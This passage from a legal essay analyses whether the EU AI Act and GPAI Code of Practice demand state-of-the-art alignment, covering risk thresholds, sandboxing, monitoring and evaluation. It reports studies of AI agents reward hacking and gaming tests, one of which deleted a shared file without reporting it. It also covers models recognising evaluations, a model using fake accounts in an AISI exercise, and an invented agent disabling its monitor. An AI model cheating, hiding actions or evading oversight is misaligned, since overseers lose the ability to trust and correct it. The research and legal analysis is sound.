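The opposite complaint is that the definition is too demanding, because a signatory has to follow a whole research field and replace tests that all its competitors still consider adequate. The recitals ease this burden by encouraging companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure and by allowing simplified compliance for smaller firms, which can also ask the AI Office for help finding and equipping external evaluators. Under Recital (c), risk assessment should also be proportionate to the risk, but the recital's details are mainly about documentation and reporting, and it does not expressly lower the standard in Measure 3.2.

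A provider who considers Method B too expensive would therefore do better to invoke the general principle of proportionality, as Mougan and colleagues describe it. The provider would have to show that a cheaper test was about as informative, or that the burden of Method B clearly outweighed what anyone could learn from it. Mougan and colleagues concede that researchers have no settled method for either comparison.

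## Must providers use state-of-the-art alignment methods, or only measure the risk?

In Article 55(1) of the AI Act, the phrase "state of the art" applies to model evaluation, in point (a), and not to mitigation. Point (b), which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", but sets no standard for the methods they use. On the wording alone, a provider must measure the risk with up-to-date methods and must also reduce it, but does not have to use the best alignment methods available.

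The end of point (a) is a weak basis for extending "state of the art" to point (b). It gives the purpose of adversarial testing as "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", but testing done to help mitigate risks is still testing. When the legislators wanted the state of the art to govern a whole set of requirements, they wrote a general clause, Article 8(1), and the chapter on general-purpose models has no such clause.

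Point (b) also lacks the qualifiers that soften other duties in the Act, such as "technically feasible" or a reference to cost, so a provider can't easily argue from the article itself that a safeguard was too expensive. Recital 114 partly supplies such a qualifier, because it describes providers as taking "appropriate measures along the entire model's lifecycle".

The best textual argument for a duty to align rests on the words "including their sources" in Article 55. If misalignment is a source of systemic risk, a provider must address the misalignment itself, not only the damage it might cause. This comes fairly close to a duty to align, but it doesn't require any particular technique. The article doesn't list the sources, and a provider can also mitigate a source by limiting what a misaligned model can reach.

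For some risks, restricting access to a model is a more obvious remedy than alignment. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a biology model that could make it easier to develop bioweapons, and gives restricting access as a typical mitigation under Article 55. A company that lets only vetted laboratories use such a model reduces the risk without changing the model's behaviour. Restricting access helps less against loss of control, because a company can lose control of a model that no one outside the company can use. Point (b) covers that case too, since it applies to risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use.

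### Alignment in the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much more explicit about alignment than the Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension during the Code's negotiation over whether "systemic risk" should mean mainly the extreme dangers that people associate with AI safety, or give equal weight to other harms. The four risks that signatories must assess for every model with systemic risk come largely from the first group: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

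In the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

Misalignment also appears in an appendix on the sources of systemic risk, as a tendency that a model may have. The appendix lists misalignment with human intent separately from misalignment with human values, and a model can have one without the other. For example, a model that helps an employer reject all applicants over fifty does what its user intends but disregards a fundamental right. The list also includes harmful resistance to having its goals changed, collusion with other models, and "lawlessness", meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in its position would have.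 Because Article 55(1)(b) covers the sources of risk, this list supports the argument that providers must deal with misalignment itself. But the listed sources are only potential ones, so a signatory has to consider them without assuming that its model has them all.

The Model Report, which a signatory gives the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, must include or link to a specification of how the company intends the model to behave. Under Measure 7.1, this covers:

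- the principles the model should follow
- how it should rank different principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins.

The AI Office can compare the specification with the model's behaviour. If the specification prohibits deceiving users and the test results show the model doing so, the company has itself supplied the evidence of misalignment. However, the Code does not regulate what the specification contains. A company could write an undemanding one, and its model would then match the company's intent while falling short of broader human values.

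Signatories must also describe the limitations of their safeguards. Measure 7.3 gives the example of a known alignment problem, in which training a model on examples of undesirable behaviour can make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify. A model penalised in training for visible deception may have become honest, or it may only deceive less visibly. A report that called the training a success without mentioning the second possibility would be incomplete.

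### "Appropriate" safeguards

Commitment 5 and Measure 5.1 contain the main rule on safety mitigations. Mitigations must be "appropriate", including sufficiently robust against people who try to defeat them, for instance by jailbreaking the model (tricking it with prompts) or retraining it to remove its refusals. According to the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a signatory cannot treat robustness as optional.

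The measure then gives eight examples of mitigations. Two clearly change the model's own behaviour: cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. Most of the others operate outside the model. A company can filter inputs and outputs, open up access in stages, give other firms tools to protect themselves, or build identification and monitoring systems for AI agents. The more ambitious examples include techniques that would give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, and "emerging" ones that make its reasoning visible or stop it from subverting its other safeguards. Because these are only examples, a signatory could leave out every alignment method among them and still comply, provided the remaining safeguards were appropriate and robust.

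The drafters were far more specific about security than about alignment. Appendix 4 lists concrete measures such as multi-factor authentication and encryption of at least 256 bits, and a signatory that departs from a listed measure must achieve the same objective in another way. One listed measure directly addresses loss of control by requiring signatories to run models inside sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company. The Code therefore gives firmer instructions for containing a misaligned model than for preventing misalignment. Presumably the drafters could draw on settled practice in computer security and had nothing comparable for alignment.

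### Does recital (a) raise the standard?

Under recital (a), appropriate measures for both assessment and mitigation are expected to "often require" at least the state of the art. The recital could therefore bring back the standard that Measure 5.1 leaves out.

There are good reasons to resist this. The drafters applied the higher standard to risk assessment but not to safeguards, and it would be strange if a recital cancelled that difference. Signatories "commit" to the commitments but only "recognise" the recitals' contents. The word "often" also leaves room for cases in which an older method is good enough.

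On the other hand, readers need some way to decide which of the three levels in the glossary's definition of "appropriate" applies to a given safeguard, and only recital (a) provides one. Its exemption for simpler methods that conclusively rule out the risk is also hard to use here, since few people would say that any current safeguard conclusively rules out loss of control.

The recital is best read as an expectation that a signatory can rebut. A signatory that relies on an older alignment method should be able to explain why that method suffices, and Measure 10.1 already requires it to keep such explanations for the AI Office. Even if read as a strict requirement, the recital would call for state-of-the-art mitigation, not necessarily state-of-the-art alignment, so a signatory with excellent monitoring and mediocre alignment training might meet it.

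The signatory's safety framework (the Framework) must also be state-of-the-art, but this adds little to recital (a) as a reason to think that mitigations must be. The Framework must outline the mitigations the company would need at each level of risk, so one could argue that planning outdated mitigations would make the Framework outdated. However, it only has to describe them at a high level, and Commitment 5 deals with their quality more directly.

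### No release unless the risk is acceptable

The strictest rule in the chapter concerns the level of risk and applies whatever methods the company has used. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must use measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add what the model tends to do. A company can therefore define its tiers for loss of control without using a measure of alignment, for example by how long a model can work unsupervised.

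The signatory then applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people or the model might get around.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may develop a model further, use it internally or sell it only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. If a risk is too high, or will foreseeably become too high soon, they must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

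This rule depends little on the quality of the alignment method, as an example with invented figures shows. A company has an AI agent that sometimes tries to switch off the software monitoring it. The company's Framework allows at most one successful attempt a month for models that can work unsupervised for several hours. The company believes its defences stop 99% of attempts, but assumes 98% to leave a safety margin.

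| | Wide release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The best available | An older method |
| Attempts | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| Tasks per day | 1,000,000 | 1,600 |
| Attempts per day | 100 | 1.6 |
| Successes in 30 days if defences stop 99% | 30 | 0.48 |
| Successes in 30 days if defences stop 98% | 60 | 0.96 |
| Within the limit? | No | Yes |

The wide release fails even though the model is ten times better behaved. The restricted release passes only because the company cut the number of tasks. At 2,000 tasks a day, the restricted release would have met the limit under the company's best estimate (0.6 successes) but exceeded it with the safety margin included (1.2).

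For a signatory, there are four possible situations:

| | Risk acceptable, with a safety margin | Risk not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the best available method | May proceed, and must give its reasons in the Model Report | May not proceed. Must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess |
| Does not use it | May proceed if its safeguards are appropriate and robust, but should have a good reason for the older method | May not proceed. The better method is an obvious next step |

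As the top right cell shows, a company cannot defend an unacceptable risk by pointing to its methods, even if they are the best in the world. On the most convincing reading of Article 9, the same is true of high-risk systems.

The bottom left cell is more debatable. With the better training, the restricted release would have had about 0.1 successful attempts a month instead of 0.96. Measure 4.2 doesn't require this improvement, because the risk is already acceptable. But Recital (a) suggests that the company should at least explain why it didn't use the better training. If that method were cheap and easy to use, it would be hard to call the older one appropriate.

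### The provider sets its own limit

In the example, the outcome depends on the limit of one success a month, which the company chose itself. If it had chosen 100, the wide release would have passed easily. The Code contains no maximum for any of the four risks.

In its position paper *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, an organisation that took part in consultations on the chapter, objects in principle to letting commercial actors decide how much of a systemic risk society has to bear. It considers every systemic risk unacceptable. It also points out that the Framework largely formalises documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. If companies are to justify a remaining risk, ALLAI wants them to show how the model benefits the public, which the Code does not require.

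ALLAI's absolute position is difficult to apply. No test can show that a capable model carries no risk, so a ban on any systemic risk would amount to a ban on the models. The Act requires providers to "mitigate" the risks, which normally means to reduce them. But the objection about who decides is strong, and legal scholars share it. Carey (2025) observes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act leaves the mitigation of systemic risk to the companies that may produce it. Carey finds this fairly normal in risk regulation, but somewhat unusual for risks this severe. Carey also expects developers to concentrate on risks they can quantify and model technically. In alignment, this would favour counting how often a model refuses bad requests over examining whether it has the right aims.

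The provider's criteria must still be appropriate, and it must justify in the Framework how they ensure that the risks are acceptable. It must finalise the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A provider under pressure to launch can still raise a limit later, but it must record how and why in a changelog and tell the AI Office.

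These rules work well against a company that wants to break its own promises, but less well against one that promised little. Against the latter, the AI Office would have to argue that the company's criteria were not appropriate, and the Code gives no figure to support that argument.

### Result, effort or justification?

Lawyers distinguish duties to achieve a result from duties to make an effort. A courier must deliver the parcel, while a doctor must treat the patient competently but does not promise a cure. Article 55(1)(b) could impose either kind of duty, or mainly a duty to give good reasons. Which duty it imposes matters most when a provider has tried every known method and the risk is still too high.

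If the duty is one of result, the company must not release the model. Commitment 5 supports this reading because it requires safeguards to "ensure" that the risks are acceptable. The lack of softening words in Article 55(1)(b) supports it too. However, the required result is an acceptable level of risk, so a company that achieves it through monitoring and restricted access has met its duty even if the model is not aligned.

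Recital 115 of the Act suggests that providers have a duty of effort. It covers serious incidents that a model causes "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks", which implies that an incident does not prove a breach. Similarly, under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. An authority judging effort would naturally compare it with what competent developers do, so this reading comes closest to making state-of-the-art alignment compulsory. However, a company that had used the best methods could claim to have done enough, even if its model was dangerous.

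Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, supports something closer to a duty for providers to justify their choices. Palumbo compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to manage systemic risks, and reads both laws as letting companies choose which of these risks to mitigate and how, under the Commission's supervision. Researchers have not agreed on a method for managing such risks, so the Commission could hardly insist on one. The Code fits this reading in many places. Signatories must explain in the Model Report why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. Companies outside the Code must show that they comply by other adequate means.

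Palumbo's interpretation draws on scholarship about the platform rules, though, and the Code is stricter in one respect, because it requires every identified risk to be acceptable before a signatory proceeds. Palumbo also warns that companies have a commercial interest in the most convenient policy. If the law required only good reasons, a well-written report could make up for a poor safeguard.

The Code largely settles the question for signatories. They may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but they have a wide choice of methods for mitigating it and must explain what they did. It is less certain whether the Act imposes the same bar on other providers. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* recounts that, during drafting, companies argued that the Code should not add obligations to those in the Act, while civil society groups pressed for stronger ones. A company that hasn't signed could argue that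 the bar on proceeding is a voluntary addition, but it would then have to explain how it had mitigated a risk that it considered unacceptable itself.

### Precaution and innovation

Recital (g) of the Code bears on this dispute because it invokes the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows authorities to act against a serious danger before science has fully established it. According to the recital, the principle is especially important for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. Loss of control fits this description, because nobody has data on a highly capable model that permanently escaped human control, and waiting for such data would defeat the purpose of the rule.

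The recital concludes from this only that Signatories should take current trends in adoption and research into account when they identify risks, so they can't ignore a danger merely because today's models are too weak to cause it. It includes no instruction to hold back a model whenever they are unsure about it. ALLAI therefore calls the Code's version of the principle weakened. The safety margin has more practical effect because it makes uncertainty count against release. A company that had little idea how well its alignment training worked would need a wide margin, and might fail its own test for that reason alone.

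Recital (f) supports more efficient alternatives that are demonstrably as safe, which suggests that providers have no duty to use any particular method. A developer that found a simpler way to keep agents under control would not have to use the established technique as well.

The recital also encourages precise safeguards over blunt ones. Its example is a method that reduces biological risks without making a model useless for medicine. For loss of control, a similar method might be training an agent to stop when a person tells it to, while leaving it able to work alone for a day. A company could reduce the risk by a similar amount by not letting the agent work alone at all. The recital acknowledges that the more precise method takes more effort, and the Code does not require a company to prefer it.

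### When a company cannot do without alignment

How much a company depends on alignment varies with how it releases the model. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, the company can watch for dangerous actions, block them and close accounts. If it lets anyone download the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model), it loses these options. It can then rely only on the behaviour it has trained into the model, which a user with modest means may be able to train away. Measure 5.1 requires signatories to take their release strategy into account and to use safeguards that withstand this kind of attack. A company that relied on alignment training to make an open release safe would have to show that the training survived attempts to remove it.

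More capable models create a similar dependence on alignment even when they run on the company's own servers. A monitor is a good safeguard against a model that can't get around it. Once tests show that a model can find gaps in the monitoring or hide its goals, the company must give the monitor less weight in its case for acceptable risk and rely more on the model's alignment. If containment no longer keeps the risk within the company's limit, better alignment may be the only "appropriate" safeguard left. If no known alignment method is good enough either, Measure 4.2 bars a signatory from proceeding with the model.

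## Is there an agreed state of the art in alignment?

The wording of the Act and the Code makes sense only if some methods are better than others and people can tell which. The Act's "generally acknowledged" level and the Code's best practice also require people to agree on which are better. But a single laboratory can set the Code's "state of the art" if it can show that its method works better.

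### What the leading developers do

The table sorts current practices by how widely the leading developers use them, based on public documents. Some companies may also use methods they have not disclosed.

| Use | Practice | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Preference training | The developer rewards the model for answers that people, or other models, rate highly |
| Nearly all | Refusal training | The model learns to decline dangerous requests |
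| Nearly all | Filters, also called classifiers | A separate program checks prompts and answers and blocks dangerous ones |
| Nearly all | Capability tests and adversarial testing | Testers measure what the model can do and try to provoke it into misbehaving |
| Mainly one or two | Training on written principles | The model learns to check its answers against a document its developer wrote |
| Mainly one or two | Monitoring of written reasoning | A person or program reads the notes a model writes while it works |
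| Mainly one or two | Monitoring of internal activity | A program looks for warning signs in the numbers the model computes |
| Mainly one or two | Published argument about misalignment risk | The company sets out why it thinks its models will not cause a catastrophe, and outsiders review the argument |
| Research | Complete reverse-engineering | Researchers try to explain everything a model computes |
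| Research | Control over generalisation | Researchers try to predict and shape what a model learns beyond its training examples |
| Research | Quantitative guarantees | A proof or calculation limits how often a model can misbehave |

The practices in the first group represent an ordinary level of care. A company that released a powerful model without refusal training or adversarial testing would be doing less than the rest of the industry. In the middle group, only training on written principles changes the model itself. The other practices help a company find misalignment or argue that there is little of it.

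Researchers have recently become less ambitious about reverse-engineering models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, gave up this goal to work on problems it could solve directly (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. OpenAI researchers also use interpretability tools on specific faults. For example, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) looked for the internal features behind misaligned answers.

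### How well do the shared safeguards work?

The security company Gray Swan runs the same tests on models from many developers. In one test, attackers try to get help with chemical weapons by using jailbreaks. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 1.4% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public competition in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

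Even the lowest of these rates gives limited protection against an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can close the account of someone who keeps trying. But a provider that relied on refusals and filters alone would have to address the risk from repeated attempts in its Model Report.

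A filter also has to be running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis of Anthropic's assessment of the dangers of its own models, highlights a gap in the company's classifiers that the company did not notice for eleven months.

Gray Swan's test of cheating comes closer to measuring alignment. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets a good score without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repetitions of each variant. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

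GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results. Grok 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs respectively.

The gap between Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% and the 1.1% of a cheaper related model, GPT-6.2 Sol, is too small to mean much, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates, which suggests that something these two companies do in training works. However, Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer explains only part of the difference.

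The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a related conclusion from its own tests, and The Decoder quotes it as saying that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape how a model cheats, and that raw capability is not the only factor. This is good evidence that alignment methods matter, but it doesn't show which method made the difference, because neither AISI nor Gray Swan trained otherwise identical models in different ways.

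### The same behaviour, measured differently

At least three groups counted cheating by AI models in 2026, but they counted different things. The figures for AISI come from The Next Web's article *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The third study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), is from the security firm Dreadnode.

| | Gray Swan | AISI | Kouremetis |
|---|---|---|---|
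| Tasks | Ordinary work for a user | Cyberattack exercises | 23 cybersecurity puzzles |
| What counts as cheating | Tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of the task, or crossing a boundary | A shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules | Getting the answer illegitimately, such as by finding a published solution |
| Size | 20 models, 25 scenarios | 475 runs per model | 22 models, 1,518 runs |
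| Result | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs | About 9% to 14% of runs for the models listed | 37.1% of successful runs, without a warning against cheating |

These results are compatible, but a provider could choose the definition that suits it. A statement that a model "cheats in 5% of cases" means little unless the reader knows the tasks, the rules and what the 5% is a share of.

Kouremetis's study also shows that cheating can distort the results of a test meant to measure something else. The models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The pass rate alone therefore overstates their skill by more than half. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in just 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a widely used cybersecurity benchmark, so even experienced auditors can get very different results.

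Overestimating a dangerous skill at least errs on the side of caution. Missing the cheating is worse, because cheating is a sign that a model disregards its instructions. Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, listing the forbidden behaviour and threatening them with automatic failure. This reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got some passes by cheating under the strictest prompt, and in four cases a warning increased the cheating.

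Asking a model what it did cannot replace reading the record of its actions. In experiments by AISI, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model said the forbidden action was allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding.

### Models that recognise a test

A more basic problem is that a model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, showed no misaligned behaviour in one of Anthropic's tests, but it had often recognised the situation as artificial. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda names this study as an influence on Google DeepMind's change of direction.

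A model may recognise that it is being tested without writing anything about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool built to detect this. One copy of the model under study turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a short written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate, so the description has to contain real information about the activity.

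Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team confirmed its findings with other methods. Such confirmation matters because the tool's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and a plausible description can be wrong.

A model that recognises it is being tested can distort the result even if it is wrong about what the test measures. Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. According to the news site Forkast, the model tried to work out what the test was for and adjust its behaviour, but in about 70% of those samples it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. The results then reflect the model's guess about the test as well as its usual behaviour.

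In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of test runs, a fifth of the true rate.

If the evaluators know the share of runs that the model recognised as tests, *r*, they can correct for it by dividing the observed rate by 1 − *r*. Here, 0.4% divided by 0.2 gives the true 2%. But if they rely on what the model writes, and it mentions the test in only half of all runs, they will divide by 0.5 and get 0.8%. If the model recognises every test, they will see no misbehaviour and the correction will not work.

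Such a disagreement followed an AISI exercise in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs. Anthropic and AISI later examined newer models using different methods, and both found far less of this behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on the reason. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation.

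One way to show external validity under the Code is to document how a test environment differs from real use. This is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests, because the document may miss the difference that matters most. Two environments can look equally realistic to evaluators while the model recognises only one of them as a test. A provider with tools for detecting this recognition would therefore have a much better case for external validity than one that only described its scenarios.

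The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, warned early in the year that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It also found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and this "chain of thought" sometimes reveals an intention to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it alongside other safeguards, while acknowledging that some misbehaviour would get past the monitor. The paper also warns that the method might be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their training decisions could weaken it.

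Both concerns have proved justified. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it then does. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including exposing its models' reasoning to this kind of grading. So a company can know about a recommended practice and still fail to follow it consistently.

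Newer models are also better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that worked on an older model may therefore miss more on a newer one.

Tools that inspect internal activity are the obvious replacement, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them. But its interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Because the team has an incentive to present its own work favourably, its doubts are strong evidence that the tools are not a settled safeguard. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

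Such a tool could still be the state of the art in the Code's terms, since a method can be at the forefront of research and still be too unreliable for a company to depend on. AI investigators with the tool did better than those without it on a benchmark that requires them to find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with finished versions of the tool for popular open models, so other laboratories can test and improve it.

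### A risk assessment and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an unusually detailed attempt to show how much all these methods prove when a company combines them. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. It also argues that monitoring, sandboxing and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these claims turned out to be wrong.

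Anthropic gives four reasons why unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It considers two of these enough only for "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they do not all fail together. But if models behave better in tests than elsewhere, that could undermine more than one reason, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models also comes partly from tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

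Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the argument for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

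METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Since Anthropic had this power, there is little reason to suspect that the reviewers' criticisms of the company were too harsh.

METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring about a different risk, that models might automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was reassured mainly by later evidence that the model could not do the work.

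In both cases, the most convincing reason to expect no catastrophe was that the model was too weak to cause one, which will stop being true if models become capable enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, still rated the risk from the models of July 2026 as low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

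The weakness is also getting harder to measure. According to the blog analysis of the *Risk Report*, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have become saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to show the limits of their abilities. Anthropic had meanwhile raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

### The case that a common practice exists

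Providers can reasonably object that this picture is too bleak. The signatories to the Safety and Security chapter are competitors, yet they all follow the same broad steps in managing risk, and that is at least the beginning of an accepted practice. At the end of July 2026, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

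Competitors also cooperate on substantive questions. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind put their names to the recommendations on chain-of-thought monitoring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could hardly have done this if they had completely different ideas of what to look for.

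Some safeguards have also improved in ways that a company can measure. Anthropic aimed to build an automated system that would find jailbreaks of its classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The company compared the system's findings with those from bounties held between April and September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal in October, almost three months early. The company judged its own work, but it had fixed the comparison in advance.

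The similarity of the frameworks is weaker evidence of an agreed state of the art than it looks. Signatories have similar frameworks partly because they all follow the same Code, and two companies can both have a risk tier for loss of control but set very different thresholds for it. OpenAI's account of its own compliance shows what OpenAI considers sufficient, but not whether other providers accept the same methods as best practice.

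The objection is strongest on results. If seven models from two companies cheat much less than the rest, better performance is evidently achievable, even if nobody outside those companies knows how. A regulator could compare a model with its competitors, as in medical device law, and ask why one cheats in half of its runs. The regulator would first have to rule out that the better models cheated less only because they recognised the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents a model from learning the answers, but not from noticing that a scenario is artificial.

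### What the phrase refers to in evaluation

"State of the art" has some meaning for evaluation methods, even without an agreed set of tests, because specialists can identify errors that a competent evaluator should no longer make. After the studies of cheating, it is hard to defend a published pass rate if nobody has read a sample of the transcripts. A misalignment test is similarly weak if the provider has not considered whether the model recognised it as a test. These requirements for how to test apply whichever benchmark a company uses.

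The most advanced methods can also be identified in some areas. For example, checking a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so is demonstrably more informative than reading its words alone, and a description of the method and its code are public. A provider whose evaluations are supposed to be "at least state-of-the-art" should be able to explain why it did not use this method or one as good. It could answer that the method has not worked on its own type of model, but not that the problem is unknown.

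Agreement does not extend to how results should be interpreted. The three studies of cheating define it differently, and no authority has decided what rate is too high. METR and Anthropic could read the same evidence and agree that the risk was low, but still disagree about how much the evidence proved. An authority applying Article 55(1)(a) can therefore identify an outdated evaluation more easily than the best one.

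### What it refers to in alignment

For alignment methods, "state of the art" covers much less. Preference training and refusal training are accepted practice by any definition, so a provider that used neither would fall short even of the "generally acknowledged" level. But every leading developer uses both, including those whose models cheat most, so a legal standard that required only these two methods would hardly distinguish a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one.

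Above that level, nobody outside the companies can rank the methods with confidence. Researchers would have to train comparable models in different ways, then measure how well aligned each one is in situations it takes to be real. The companies rarely publish such experiments on their most capable models, and how to measure alignment in those situations is still an unsolved problem.

A provider also cannot be sure that combining several methods makes up for this. The essay *Returning to ARC*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes current attempts to shape what models learn as promising but closely correlated. Very capable models might learn to behave well in training only because good behaviour is rewarded, however developers arrange the details, and then none of these methods would work. The researcher guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control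 will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. They will probably hold on that estimate, but few engineers in other fields would call a method with that chance of failure established.

Naming an alignment method does little to show that a provider's safeguards are "appropriate", as the Code requires. A provider that says it used the same kind of training as its competitors shows only that it followed common practice. It needs evidence about its own model, and the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the evaluations that produced it.

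## Can an unpublished method be the state of the art?

Outsiders cannot rank alignment methods with confidence, partly because companies keep many of the details secret. Suppose one company has developed the best method and told nobody. Its competitors probably do not have to match it, because they had no way of knowing about it. But the inventor can rely on the method to meet its own obligations if it can show the AI Office that the method works. Neither the Act nor the Code settles this expressly, so these conclusions depend on the wording of both and on how the EU's highest court has interpreted a similar phrase.

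### What the wordings suggest

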